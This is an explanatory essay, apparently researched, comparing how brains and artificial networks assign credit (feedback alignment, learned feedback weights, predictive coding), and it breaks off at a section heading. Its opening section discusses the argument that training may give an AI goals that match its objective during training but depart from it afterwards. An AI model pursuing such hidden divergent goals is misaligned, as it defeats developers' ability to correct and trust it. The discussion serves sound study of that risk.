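# Whether brains approximate backpropagation, and what that means for comparing AI training with evolution

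## The argument from evolution, backpropagation, and why the brain matters

Nearly all modern artificial neural networks learn using backpropagation. This algorithm works backwards from the error in a network's output to compute how much each connection contributed to it, and the training program then adjusts each connection slightly to reduce the error. Brains also learn by changing connections. Their synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another, grow stronger or weaker with experience, but nobody has yet established what determines which synapses change or by how much. Some neuroscientists think the cortex, the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain, does something close to backpropagation. Others think it works differently, for example by letting neural activity settle into a corrected pattern before any synapse changes.

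The question also bears on a dispute about the risks of advanced AI. Natural selection shaped human beings by a single criterion, success at passing on genes, yet human beings mostly want other things. Some writers on AI take this as a warning that an AI may end up with goals other than the ones its developers trained it for. Their critics prefer to compare AI training with the learning in one person's brain over a lifetime, and they usually draw less alarming conclusions. The strength of that comparison depends partly on how brains learn.

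### The argument from evolution

The best-known statement of the argument is in *AGI Ruin* (2022), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with AI risk. *AGI Ruin* lists 43 reasons why artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as broadly capable as a person, is likely to be lethal. Number 16 concerns the loss function, the formula that scores a network's output during training. Yudkowsky argues that even very hard training on an exact loss function does not give the AI that function as an internal goal that it keeps pursuing when its surroundings change. As evidence, he writes that "Humans don't explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness."

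Inclusive genetic fitness measures how well an organism passes on its heritable traits. It counts the offspring the organism produces by its own efforts, plus its effect on the number of offspring its relatives have, weighted by how closely they are related. A full sister has a weight of a half, and a first cousin an eighth. A woman who has one fewer child so that her sister can raise three more increases her inclusive fitness, since 3 × ½ − 1 = ½. The measure does not count copies of the DNA molecule. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that an organism that packed spare copies of its genome into every cell would not be any fitter, because selection spreads traits, whatever happens to encode them. Traits that raise inclusive fitness become more common, and evolution's "goal" is shorthand for this, since evolution does not aim at anything.

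People come from a process that optimised for fitness, but they care about food, sex, status, friends and their own children. Among our ancestors, these wants were correlated with having descendants. People can now satisfy many of them without having descendants, and the standard example is contraception, which the MIRI text uses in its item 15. Yudkowsky attributes this change to modern technology, which developed far too quickly for selection to respond, and not to farming, which he puts some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year human takeoff. Gradient descent, the standard method for training AI, is also an outer process that scores behaviour and alters whatever produces it. An AI might therefore acquire goals that fit its training objective during training but depart from it afterwards, when the AI has more options.

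Yudkowsky also has arguments that don't depend on the example. He thinks a limited search will find a system that scores well while pursuing something else before it finds one that pursues the score itself. He also sees an asymmetry between beliefs and goals. Training corrects a false belief because the belief leads to wrong predictions, but a goal that matches the training objective on every training case and differs elsewhere produces no error to correct. In item 21 he expects this of optimisation processes in general, including natural selection and gradient descent.

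The single case of evolution shows that a process that selects things by a criterion can produce things whose goals are not that criterion. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* grants this. The stronger conclusion, that we should expect the same from AI training, requires evolution and AI training to be alike in the respects that produced the mismatch.

Critics answer that training an AI is more like the learning within one person's lifetime than like evolution. Steven Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* compares the genome to the code that engineers write, and a lifetime's learning to the training run. Some critics add that exact gradients let developers steer an AI's training more finely than anyone can steer evolution or a human upbringing. Nora Belrose argues this in the discussion under *Thoughts on AI is easy to control by Pope and Belrose*.

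### Credit assignment and the gradient

When a network makes an error, it is hard to know which parts of it should change. *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) describes this credit assignment problem as pinpointing the components responsible for an error in the output. "Credit" here covers both blame for errors and praise for successes. Stanford HAI's *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* gives the example of a tennis player who has just mishit a ball and has 100 trillion synapses that might be at fault.

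Depth makes the problem hard. Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues note in *Backpropagation and the brain* that cortical synapses sit inside multilayered networks, so it is difficult to determine how changing any one of them affects behaviour. A synapse in an early layer acts on the muscles only through everything downstream of it, so strengthening it may help or hurt depending on connections several steps away.

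In an artificial network each connection has a strength, its weight, which is simply a number. Suppose that raising one weight by 0.01 raises the error by 0.02. The slope of the error with respect to that weight is 2, and lowering the weight should help. The gradient is the full list of such slopes, one for every weight in the network. Gradient descent uses the list in the obvious way, changing all the weights at once, each in the direction that lowers the error and in proportion to its slope:

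change in weight = − (learning rate) × (slope of the error for that weight)

The learning rate is a small constant that sets the size of the step. After the step the slopes are different, so the program computes them again and takes another step.

One way to find the slopes is to change a single weight slightly, run the whole network, measure how the error changed, restore the weight, and repeat for every other weight. A network with a billion weights would need a billion runs for one small training step. Backpropagation finds the same slopes with one forward and one backward pass through the network, which together take about as much computation as a few ordinary runs. Without that saving, training at today's scale with exact gradients would be infeasible.

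A brain has no program standing outside it with a list of every synapse, which is why neuroscientists look for local learning rules: rules by which a synapse changes using only signals available at that synapse. The classic example goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection strengthens when the neuron on one side repeatedly helps to fire the neuron on the other. In its simplest form:

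change in weight = (learning rate) × (activity of the sending neuron) × (activity of the receiving neuron)

The activity of both neurons is available at the synapse that connects them, so the Hebbian formula needs no signal from elsewhere in the network. But the formula has no term for how good the result was. A purely Hebbian network therefore stores what tends to occur together and can't adjust its connections in response to errors.

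### One update by hand

Song and colleagues describe a bear that, on seeing a river, expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an injured ear. The bear should then lower its expectation of the sound but keep its expectation of the smell unchanged.

The smallest network that fits the story has one input (the sight), one hidden unit between input and output, and two outputs (sound and smell). Call the weight from the input to the hidden unit *w*, and the weights from the hidden unit to the two outputs *a* and *b*. The network is linear, so the activity passed along each connection is the activity of the sending unit times the weight. Set the input to 1 and all three weights to 1. The hidden unit then has activity 1, and so do both outputs. The targets are 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell, which makes the first output wrong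 by 1 and the second exactly right. Take as the error half the sum of the squared differences:

error = ½ × (1² + 0²) = 0.5

(The half is there only to cancel a factor of 2 in the slopes.)

Now the backward pass. The slope for each output weight is the difference at its output times the activity of the hidden unit:

- slope for *a* = 1 × 1 = 1
- slope for *b* = 0 × 1 = 0

The input weight takes more work, because it affects both outputs. Its slope collects the difference at each output, multiplied by the weight that leads there, and then multiplies the sum by the input:

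- slope for *w* = (1 × *a* + 0 × *b*) × 1 = 1

The sum in brackets is the hidden unit's share of the error. In a network with more layers, the procedure repeats, with each layer's errors passing back through the connecting weights to give the errors of the layer before. This backward pass applies the chain rule of calculus repeatedly and gives the algorithm its name.

With a learning rate of 0.3, *w* falls from 1 to 0.7, *a* falls from 1 to 0.7, and *b* stays at 1. If we show the network the river again, the hidden unit has activity 0.7. The first output is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, about halfway to its target. The second output was right before the update, but now it is wrong, at 0.7 × 1 = 0.70.

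The arithmetic is correct, and the total error has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.17, as expected from gradient descent with a small enough step. The second output moved off its target for two reasons. First, each slope describes the effect of changing one weight while the others stay fixed, but all the weights change together. Second, a squared error is flat at its minimum, so moving the second output slightly off its target adds almost nothing to the error, and the second output contributes nothing to the slope for *w*.

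Lowering the learning rate does not fix this. At a rate of 0.01 the outputs become about 0.980 and 0.990, so the second still worsens by roughly half as much as the first improves. Song and colleagues also found in their simulations that the learning rate has little effect on the direction in which the outputs move. Repeated exposure fixes the problem slowly, and at the original rate a second exposure brings the smell back up to 0.73 and a third to 0.78. Setting *a* to 0 and leaving the other two weights alone would fix it directly, but gradient descent does not get there in one step.

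Song and colleagues regard this detour as a serious problem for an animal, which may have to act on its predictions while it is still learning. They link it to catastrophic interference, in which a network loses old memories as it acquires new ones. The bear is a thought experiment and does not show that real animals escape such losses, but it gives a clear case in which backpropagation and some other method would change the same network differently.

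The example also shows where backpropagation stops being local. Updating *a* requires the activity of the hidden unit and the error at the output it feeds, which might both be present at the synapse. Updating *w* requires the error at an output that its synapse does not touch, and the strength of *a*, which is on the other side of the hidden unit. A Hebbian rule would need neither the error nor the strength of *a*, but it would have strengthened all three connections because every unit was active, and the bear would have expected the sound of water more strongly than before.

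### What is optimised, and how credit is assigned

Comparisons between evolution, brains and AI training often conflate two questions. The first is what the process changes, which could be a genome, the synapses of one brain, or the weights of a network. The second is how the process determines which parts to change.

| Process | What changes | What supplies the score | How credit reaches the parts |
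|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The genome, over generations | Inclusive genetic fitness | Whole organisms leave more or fewer descendants; no gene receives an error of its own |
| Learning within a lifetime | The synapses of one brain | Reward circuitry and errors of prediction | Disputed |
| AI training | The weights of a network | A loss function or reward that developers choose | Backpropagation computes a slope for every weight |

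Reward circuitry here means the largely innate brain systems that determine which experiences, such as tasting sugar or being with friends, reinforce behaviour. Because this circuitry comes from the genome, it is one of the main ways evolution influences what people want.

What is optimized and how it is optimized can vary separately. An engineer could train a network by evolution, repeatedly making many slightly altered copies of its weights and keeping the ones that score best. Or the engineer could use gradient descent, the method that trains today's AI, to tune a handful of settings in a learning program and leave the program to learn the rest. Those settings would resemble a genome, because they would set up the learning program much as a genome sets up a brain.

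*The Evolution Argument Sucks* separates the two objections. It mentions for completeness that developers do not train AIs by evolution. Its main objection is that selection produces a genome, from which a brain must then grow and learn, whereas a training run produces the finished AI. A genome of modest size could hardly specify an adult who reliably wants some abstract thing in every environment, so on this view, selection's failure to produce such adults reveals little about whether training a network directly would fail too. This reasoning holds whether the brain learns by backpropagation or by some method nobody has thought of yet. Byrnes's pairing of the genome with code is also about which layers correspond. He does not take it to show that AI will be safe, and he expects very difficult problems in getting an AI's own goals right under either development path.

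The learning rule matters to a different claim, which is that brains and AI systems learn in the same way, so how experience shapes a person's values is a guide to how training shapes an AI's.

### How the brain could help either side

Suppose first that the cortex does approximate backpropagation. The lifetime comparison then holds on both counts, because in both cases a large network changes directly, along something like a gradient. Critics of the evolution argument could point to ordinary people as the nearest thing we have to a trained general intelligence, and their adult values bear a recognisable relation to what they found rewarding while growing up. But the same finding would weaken the case of critics who rely on the precision of gradients, because people are notoriously hard to steer. If people already learn by something like gradient descent, following a gradient cannot be what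 makes an AI steerable. The advantage would have to come from elsewhere, such as the developers' control over the data and the reward.

If the brain instead assigns credit very differently from backpropagation, defenders of the evolution argument can ask why lifetime learning is a better comparison than evolution, since both differ from AI training in method. The precision argument holds up better in this case, because AI training would be more exact than either biological process and neither would be much of a precedent for it.

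Whether the brain approximates backpropagation may not matter to this dispute. Yudkowsky argues that training data cannot correct a goal that fits every training case, and he applies this to both natural selection and gradient descent. If he is right, finding backpropagation in the cortex would do little to strengthen or weaken his argument. The brain's learning rule is relevant evidence only to the extent that different rules, given the same experiences and rewards, lead to different goals.

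Lillicrap and colleagues think evolution gives a hint about which learning rule to expect in the brain. Yuan (2020), in *New Hinton Nature Paper Revisits Backpropagation*, quotes their reasoning that, because following a gradient works so well in deep networks, the slow evolution of the thousands of genes that control the brain would probably favour coming as close as possible to the gradients for its trillions of synapses. In this argument, selection acts on a small genome, which sets up a learning rule for a vast number of connections. Song and colleagues use the same kind of argument to reach the opposite conclusion. In their simulations, a network that settles its activity before changing its weights learned better than backpropagation on tasks like those that animals face, so they suggest that evolution may have favoured that method. Both arguments assume that selection found the better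 learner, but the two groups disagree about which learner that is, and only evidence from the brain can settle the question.

A cortical version of backpropagation also faces engineering problems. The recent paper *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* lists several, with proposed solutions. For example, standard backpropagation uses the network in one phase and teaches it in another, and it has to store the activity of the first phase for use in the second, but a living brain has no obvious pause between the two. The bear's network also shows an older difficulty, which neuroscientists call the weight transport problem. The hidden unit's share of the error was the error at the output multiplied by *a*, the strength of the forward connection. In a brain, that error would have to come back along a separate connection of the same strength, and neurons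 have no known way of copying a strength from one connection to another.

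## Learning through feedback connections that do not match the forward ones

Stephen Grossberg named the weight transport problem in 1987, soon after backpropagation became popular. Francis Crick (1989) wrote in *The recent excitement about neural networks* that "it is unlikely that the brain actually uses back propagation". Taken literally, the algorithm seemed to him to require information to travel rapidly backwards along a neuron's axon from each of its synapses. Axons do carry material backwards, but Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) note in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* that this transport is orders of magnitude slower than neural activity.

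Backpropagation faced other objections besides weight transport. It needs errors that can be positive or negative, but a neuron cannot fire fewer than zero spikes per second. It also needs separate phases and stored activity. Unlike known feedback in the brain, it sends errors through a separate channel that changes the weights without affecting the activity of the neurons it reaches. Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, consider the sign of the error one of the weaker objections, but treat weight transport and the separate channel as the serious ones.

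Feedback alignment and related methods remove the need for feedback weights to match the forward ones. In their standard form, they still send signed errors through a separate channel in a separate phase, and they still need stored activity from the forward pass. Models that carry the error in neural activity itself, or in a neuron's dendrites, address more of the objections to backpropagation in the brain.

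### Fixed random feedback

In the bear's network, errors came back to the hidden unit through the forward weights. Feedback alignment replaces those weights, on the return journey only, with random numbers, which the modeller draws once, before training, and never changes:

backpropagation: δ = Wᵀe

feedback alignment: δ = Be

Here *e* is the list of output errors, *W* is the table of forward weights from the hidden units to the outputs, and Wᵀ is *W* with its rows and columns swapped, so that it leads from the outputs back to the hidden units. *B* is a table of random numbers with the same shape as Wᵀ, and δ is the list of error signals, one for each hidden unit. Each synapse onto a hidden unit changes by minus the learning rate times that unit's error signal times the activity of the sending neuron. The output weights learn as they do in backpropagation.

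Learning can still work even though about half of the random return connections will have the wrong sign, as a very small network illustrates. It has one input, one hidden unit and one output, with a weight *w* into the hidden unit and a weight *a* out of it. The input and target are both 1, both weights start at 0.1, and the learning rate is 0.3. The return connection is fixed at −1, the wrong sign for a positive *a*.

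| Update | *w* | *a* | Output (target 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1 | −0.20 | 0.13 | −0.03 |
| 2 | −0.50 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| 3 | −0.82 | −0.09 | 0.07 |
| 4 | −1.09 | −0.31 | 0.34 |
| 5 | −1.29 | −0.53 | 0.68 |
| 6 | −1.39 | −0.65 | 0.90 |
| 7 | −1.41 | −0.69 | 0.98 |

The first update moves *w* the wrong way and makes the output worse. As *w* keeps falling, the hidden unit's activity becomes negative. The output weight *a* follows the ordinary rule, which then pushes *a* negative too, because a negative weight times a negative activity raises the output. By the third update, *a* has the same sign as the return connection, so the feedback points the right way and the error shrinks fast.

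If the return weight is *r* and the input is 1, each update changes *w* by −(rate) × (error) × *r* and *a* by −(rate) × (error) × *w*. So *r* × (change in *a*) equals *w* × (change in *w*), which for small steps is the change in ½*w*². If *w* starts near zero, *w*² grows whichever way *w* moves, so *r* × *a* grows too and *a* takes on the sign of *r*. With several outputs, the sum of *r* × *a* over the outputs grows, so the list of forward weights turns towards the list of return weights.

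Lillicrap and colleagues describe the same thing in larger networks. Information about *B* builds up in the early weights, which then push *W* into rough agreement with *B*. To show this, they trained the early weights with the later ones frozen, then did the reverse. After those two stages, errors sent through *B* trained the hidden layer effectively.

They measured the agreement as an angle. The signal from *B* and the signal from Wᵀ are both lists with one number per hidden unit, so each is an arrow in a space with that many dimensions:

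cos(angle) = (sum of the products of matching entries) ÷ (length of one × length of the other)

When the angle between the feedback signal and the backpropagation signal is 0°, the two point in the same direction. Below 90°, a small enough step still lowers the error on that example, and above 90° it raises it. Unrelated signals are usually close to 90° apart, because two independent directions in a space with very many dimensions are nearly always almost perpendicular. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* uses this fact to test whether a local learning rule has come to imitate backpropagation. The cosine of the angle can also be used to compare methods as different as natural selection and exact gradients. In Lillicrap and colleagues' simulations, the angle started near 90° and soon shrank but never reached zero, and the network still learned as quickly as with backpropagation.

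Those simulations were small. In one, a network with 30 inputs, 20 hidden units and 10 outputs had to learn a random linear function. Backpropagation and feedback alignment both quickly reduced the error towards zero, while a method that gave every neuron the same reward learned slowly. An error signal specific to each neuron therefore helped, even when it was crude. On MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, feedback alignment misread 2.1% of the test images and backpropagation 2.4%, with settings tuned for backpropagation. When half of the forward and half of the return connections were deleted at random, feedback alignment's error rate rose only to 2.4%.

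Lillicrap and colleagues also partly answered two of the other objections. They built a network of units that fire at random, with three hidden layers of 1,500 units each, and ran the forward and returning signals at the same time, with no pause between images. It misclassified 1.8% of the test digits. The feedback neurons had a steady background level of firing and signalled a negative error by firing less, as climbing fibres do in the cerebellum. However, the returning signal did not affect the activity of the neurons it reached, and the team thought it more likely that feedback in real circuits does.

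### Direct feedback and learned feedback

In Arild Nøkland's direct feedback alignment (2016), the output errors reach each hidden layer through its own fixed random connections instead of passing back through the later layers, so no layer has to wait for later ones to compute their error signals. A brain using this method would need long-range connections from wherever it computes the error, but not a chain of return connections that mirrors the forward one.

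Other rules let the return connections learn. In one that John Kolen and Jordan Pollack proposed in 1994, the forward weight from neuron *i* to neuron *j* changes in proportion to the activity of *i* times the error at *j*. The return weight from *j* to *i* changes by the same amount, and both weights also decay slightly at every step. Both connections link the same two neurons, so neither update requires information about the other's strength. Because the two weights receive identical changes, only decay affects the difference between them. Decay shrinks that difference, so the return weights end up matching the forward ones. At 1% a step, a difference of 1 falls to about 0.37 after 100 steps and below 0.01 after 500.

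The weight mirror, which Mohamed Akrout and colleagues introduced in 2019, reaches a similar match through noise. The neurons of one layer fire at random and drive the next layer, and each return synapse strengthens according to how strongly the activity of the two neurons it connects is correlated. A stronger forward connection produces a stronger correlation, so the return weights become proportional to the forward weights. The method requires periods in which neurons send noise instead of processing input.

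Sign-symmetry is a compromise in which the feedback connections have the same signs as the forward weights but not the same sizes. The brain would still have to match the signs, but that requires much less information than matching the exact sizes.

### How well these rules scale

MNIST is easy enough that a weak learning rule can do well on it, so Bartunov and colleagues moved to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They used networks in which each neuron receives input from a small patch of the image, as in the visual system, but neurons do not share weights. Most image networks are convolutional, meaning they apply the same weights at every position in the image, and real neurons have no known way to do that.

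On ImageNet, feedback alignment misclassified 93.08% of the test images, compared with 71.43% for backpropagation in the same network and 63.93% for backpropagation in a convolutional one. It was right about a quarter as often as backpropagation in the same network. Target propagation, which sends each layer a desired activity instead of an error, misclassified at least 98%. Direct feedback alignment did not run because its connections from the output to every hidden neuron needed more than the graphics processor's 16 gigabytes of memory. The team had chosen its smaller networks to suit target propagation and thought it premature to conclude that target propagation could not do well on ImageNet.

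The first attempts to improve on random feedback weights made them less random. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) reports that sign-symmetry has approached backpropagation on ImageNet, and that rules that learn the feedback weights have come closer still. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of how neural networks compute and learn, put the weight mirror and Kolen-Pollack within about one percentage point of backpropagation on ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network. They also list Product Feedback Alignment, whose better version trails backpropagation by 0.4 points on the smaller ResNet-18.

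Learning with fixed random feedback has improved too, though by much less. Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath (2026) asked in *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment* why alignment stops early in deep networks. They trained convolutional networks of one to four layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and accuracy fell as they added layers. In the four-layer network, the upper layers aligned with their feedback but the lower ones did not.

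Boeshertz and colleagues traced the failure to a lack of variety in the weight updates. If a network's updates nearly all point in the same direction, it explores very little, and its forward weights have few chances to align with the feedback weights. They measured the effective number of independent directions among gradients from successive stages of training, out of a maximum of 100. Backpropagation came close to 100, while feedback alignment stayed below 20 and ended at 12.

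The researchers tried two remedies. The first was Muon, a method of applying updates that gives equal weight to every direction present in an update. It raised the four-layer network's accuracy from 59.5% to 69.5%. The second was batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activity using statistics from a whole batch of examples. To check their explanation, they also did the reverse, restricting the updates to two or five directions. This hardly hurt backpropagation but severely impaired feedback alignment.

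On ResNet-18 the effect was larger. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, plain feedback alignment scored 1.4%, barely above guessing, and both remedies together raised the score to 46.1%. The best result with backpropagation was 76.8%. The table gives the hardest test for each approach. Because the tests differ, each score is comparable only with the backpropagation score in its row.

| Rule | Return connections | Test | Correct | Backpropagation | Reported by |
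|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment | Fixed, random | ImageNet, no shared weights | 6.9% | 28.6% | Bartunov and colleagues |
| Feedback alignment, both remedies | Fixed, random | Tiny ImageNet (200 categories), ResNet-18 | 24.3% | 50.0% (best setting) | Boeshertz and colleagues |
| Kolen-Pollack | Learned | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 77.1% | Al Mubasher and Awad |
| Weight mirror | Learned | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.6% | 77.1% | Al Mubasher and Awad |
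| Product Feedback Alignment | No explicit match to the forward weights | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 68.5% to 69.3% | 69.7% | Al Mubasher and Awad |

Al Mubasher and Awad also compared ten families of learning rules against six features of backpropagation that brains seem to lack, including matching weights, stored activity and the need to finish the forward pass before learning begins. By their count, feedback alignment removes the matching weights but keeps most of the other features, and direct feedback alignment also lets layers update without waiting for one another. No family removes all six and still scales like backpropagation. The rules that do best on large tasks stay close to the gradient.

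### Feedback alignment at the speed of neurons

Most of these tests ran in discrete steps and always paired the error for an image with the activity from that same image. In a brain, signals take time to travel, so the next image may arrive before the error from the last one. In *Does Feedback Alignment Work at Biological Timescales?*, Bacvanski, Ziyin and Poggio (2025) built a model without separate phases, in which activity and weights change continuously and together. Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the product of the activity and the error signal arriving at the synapse at that moment. Both the forward and the return weights learn, so the model is closer to Kolen-Pollack than to the original fixed feedback.

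From these equations they derived a simple rule. If the network sees an image for a time *T* and the error arrives late or early by a delay *D*, then

useful weight change ∝ *T* − |*D*|, or zero if the delay is longer than *T*

If an image is shown for 50 milliseconds and its error signal arrives 20 milliseconds late, the two overlap for 30 milliseconds, so the synapse gets 60% of the useful change. For the other 20 milliseconds, it pairs the error with the wrong image.

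Simulations were consistent with this. On MNIST digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, networks with one or two hidden layers learned well until the delay approached the time each image was shown, and then their accuracy fell to about 10%, the level of guessing. When errors had to pass back layer by layer, deeper networks tolerated less delay and needed each image to be shown for longer, because each layer adds lag.

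Bacvanski and colleagues then set the time constants to values that biologists have measured. Signals passed between neurons in 5 to 30 milliseconds, and each image was shown for 50 milliseconds. Learning became reliable only when the time constant for synaptic change exceeded about 2 seconds, or 40 times the viewing time. They interpret this constant as the window during which activity and error can jointly alter a synapse. Estimates of that window in living tissue range from about 0.3 to 10 seconds, so the requirement is biologically possible, and experimenters can test it. But the same constant also divides every weight change in the equations, so a longer window means smaller steps, and part of the result may be due to small steps being more stable.

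The tasks were also very easy. The network with one hidden layer got 92.1% of the shrunken digits right and the one with two got 89.2%, but a classifier with no hidden layer gets over 89%, so this task hardly needs credit assignment through depth. Telling apart points on two concentric circles is a better test, because a classifier without hidden layers scores only 75%, and the model scored between 94.7% and 96.8%. The model leaves out spikes, and unlike real synapses, it learns almost equally well from an error that arrives before the image. The results show that feedback of this kind can work without separate phases in small networks, and that delay becomes a harder problem as networks get deeper.

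### From simulations to brains

The brain might still use a learning rule that fails on ImageNet, because the network being tested lacks much that a brain has, such as structure inherited from evolution and several kinds of plasticity. A poor score may reflect what is missing as much as the rule itself. Bartunov and colleagues considered this objection and answered that people learn complex tasks that have little to do with their evolution, which suggests that the brain has a powerful general-purpose learning algorithm. If the learning rule is too weak, they argued, adding other features to the model is unlikely to reveal much about the brain.

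I think that answer is a good reason to want rules that scale, but a weaker reason to reject a rule that has failed so far. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 1.4% to 46.1% with the same fixed random feedback, and anyone who had seen only the lower figure would have concluded that the rule could not learn the task. Hardware also favours backpropagation. Al Mubasher and Awad point out that today's processors suit its large, synchronised matrix multiplications and run sparse local updates less efficiently, so engineers have had more success with it partly for reasons unrelated to brains.

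Weight sharing is a weaker excuse for feedback alignment's failures. It makes alignment harder in convolutional networks, and the brain does not have it, but when Bartunov and colleagues removed it, feedback alignment still reached only 6.9% accuracy. Muon, one of the 2026 remedies, needs information about a whole table of weight updates at once, which no single synapse has, and Boeshertz and colleagues present it as a probe, not as a model of the brain. Normalisation, another remedy, has closer biological counterparts. Fixed random feedback also needs much more training data than backpropagation on large problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn*. This counts against it as an explanation of how animals learn quickly.

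How much the failures matter depends on how deep the brain's learning circuits are. Bacvanski and colleagues note that nobody is sure, and that shallow networks can model some parts of the brain. The simulations are therefore strongest as evidence against the idea that the brain relies only on fixed random feedback to assign credit through many layers. They are much weaker evidence about shallow circuits, or about a cortex in which the feedback connections also learn.

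A learning rule can scale well without being the one the brain uses. The weight mirror performs almost as well as backpropagation, which shows that a network can learn well without copying its forward weights into its feedback connections. Experiments on living tissue would be needed to show whether feedback synapses in the cortex change in the way the weight mirror requires.

These results mostly answer the weight transport problem, which was the most famous reason for thinking that a brain could not follow a gradient. The two rules in the table that learn their return weights do well because those weights come to match the forward ones. A brain using either rule would follow something close to the gradient, which would weaken the argument from the precision of AI training.

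## Errors carried by neural activity and by dendrites

Learned return weights remove the need to copy connection strengths, but the rules that use them still send errors through a separate channel that doesn't change the activity of the neurons it reaches. Feedback connections in the cortex do change neurons' activity, so in *Backpropagation and the brain* (2020), Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues proposed that this change can represent a neuron's error.

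Suppose a neuron fires 20 times a second when an image appears, and 23 times a second once feedback from higher areas has arrived. The difference of +3 is its error signal, and each synapse onto the neuron follows the rule

change in weight = (learning rate) × (activity with feedback − activity without it) × (activity of the sending neuron)

All of these activities belong to the two neurons that the synapse joins. The difference can be negative, so the objection about signed errors no longer applies either. But the proposal leaves open how feedback would push each neuron in the right direction by roughly the right amount, and how the synapse would compare two levels of activity.

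The main reason to expect the cortex to approximate backpropagation is that the algorithm works so well in artificial networks. O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, treats the question as practically settled, because every powerful modern network learns by backpropagation and no alternative has performed nearly as well. The cortex is also a deep network that acquires general skills, so on this reasoning it must somehow approximate the same algorithm. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* adds that activity patterns in trained deep networks resemble those in the cortex.

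Neither point is decisive. Backpropagation's record partly reflects the hardware it runs on, and two systems that solve similar visual tasks might develop similar patterns whatever rule trained them. Galloni, Peddada and colleagues point out in *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* (2025) that learning succeeds only if it moves the brain's parameters in a direction that reduces error. When the changes are small, any learner that improves must therefore be moving within 90° of the gradient step. The claim that the cortex approximates backpropagation is stronger, because it also requires that the angle be small and that feedback carrying neuron-specific error signals make it small.

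### Predictive coding

The most fully worked-out model of this kind began as a theory of perception. In Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard's 1999 version, each level of the visual system predicts the activity of the level below, and the prediction error travels upwards. Whittington and Bogacz (2017), in *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network*, adapted the theory to supervised learning. Each unit in their network has a value node, which holds its activity, and an error node, which holds the difference between that activity and the prediction. They put the input at the top of the hierarchy and the output at the bottom, so predictions run from input to output as in an ordinary forward pass.

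Write *x* for a unit's activity and *p* for the prediction it receives, which is the sum of the activities in the layer before it, each times the connecting weight. Then

error: *e* = *x* − *p*

energy: *E* = ½ × (sum of *e*² over all units)

The energy measures how badly the layers disagree. The activities and the weights both change to lower it, the activities quickly and the weights slowly.

A hidden unit's activity affects the energy in two ways. Raising it raises the unit's own error by the same amount, and lowers each error in the next layer by that amount times the connecting weight. Following the slope of the energy downhill therefore gives

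rate of change of *x* = − *e* + (sum over the next layer of *e* × connecting weight)

In a nonlinear network, each term in the sum also includes the slope of the unit's response. The slope of the energy with respect to a weight gives the learning rule:

change in weight = (learning rate) × (*e* of the receiving unit) × (*x* of the sending unit)

This is a Hebbian product of the activities on either side of the connection, except that one of the two nodes signals an error.

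When the network receives only an input, its activities settle until every error is zero, and its output is the same as in an ordinary forward pass. To train the network, Whittington and Bogacz also fix the output nodes at their targets. The errors can then no longer all be zero, so the network settles into the state with the lowest energy before the weights change.

The bear's network shows what happens. With its input and weights still at 1 and its targets at 0 and 1, a hidden activity of *x* gives the energy

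*E* = ½ × [(*x* − 1)² + (0 − *x*)² + (1 − *x*)²]

The minimum is at *x* = 2/3, where the hidden unit's error is −1/3, the sound's is −2/3 and the smell's is +1/3. Since the hidden activity has stopped changing, the hidden unit's error must equal the sum of the next layer's errors, each multiplied by its weight, which is −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3.

Backpropagation and predictive coding use the same formula to find the hidden unit's share of the error, and differ only in the activities they put into it. Backpropagation uses the activities from the forward pass, when the hidden unit was at 1, while predictive coding uses those after settling, when it is at 0.67.

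### When the two updates agree

The less settling moves the hidden activities from their forward-pass values, the more closely the two updates match. If the network already predicts the target perfectly, the activities don't move and neither method changes the weights. If the prediction is nearly right, the activities move only a little and the updates are similar.

For larger errors, Whittington and Bogacz used a setting of the model that they call the variance of the output. It expresses how noisy the network takes the target to be, and the network divides each output error by it. A high variance weakens the target's pull on the hidden units. It also shrinks every weight change, so they raised the learning rate to compensate. In the bear's network this works out as follows, with each change multiplied by the variance and shown before the learning rate:

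| Output variance | Hidden activity after settling | Change in *w* | Change in *a* (sound) | Change in *b* (smell) | Angle to backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | −0.33 | −0.44 | +0.22 | 23° |
| 10 | 0.917 | −0.83 | −0.84 | +0.08 | 3.7° |
| 100 | 0.990 | −0.98 | −0.98 | +0.01 | 0.4° |
| Backpropagation | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0° |

The increase in the smell weight at a variance of 1 departs from the gradient, and some researchers think this departure leads to better learning than backpropagation.

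Whittington and Bogacz then trained networks with two hidden layers of 600 units on the MNIST digits, using variances of 1 and 100 and 20 settling steps per update. Both versions, and the same network trained with backpropagation, ended with no errors on the training images and 1.7% to 1.8% error on the validation images. The learning curve was closer to that of backpropagation with the higher variance, but the network learned well with either.

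### Equilibrium propagation

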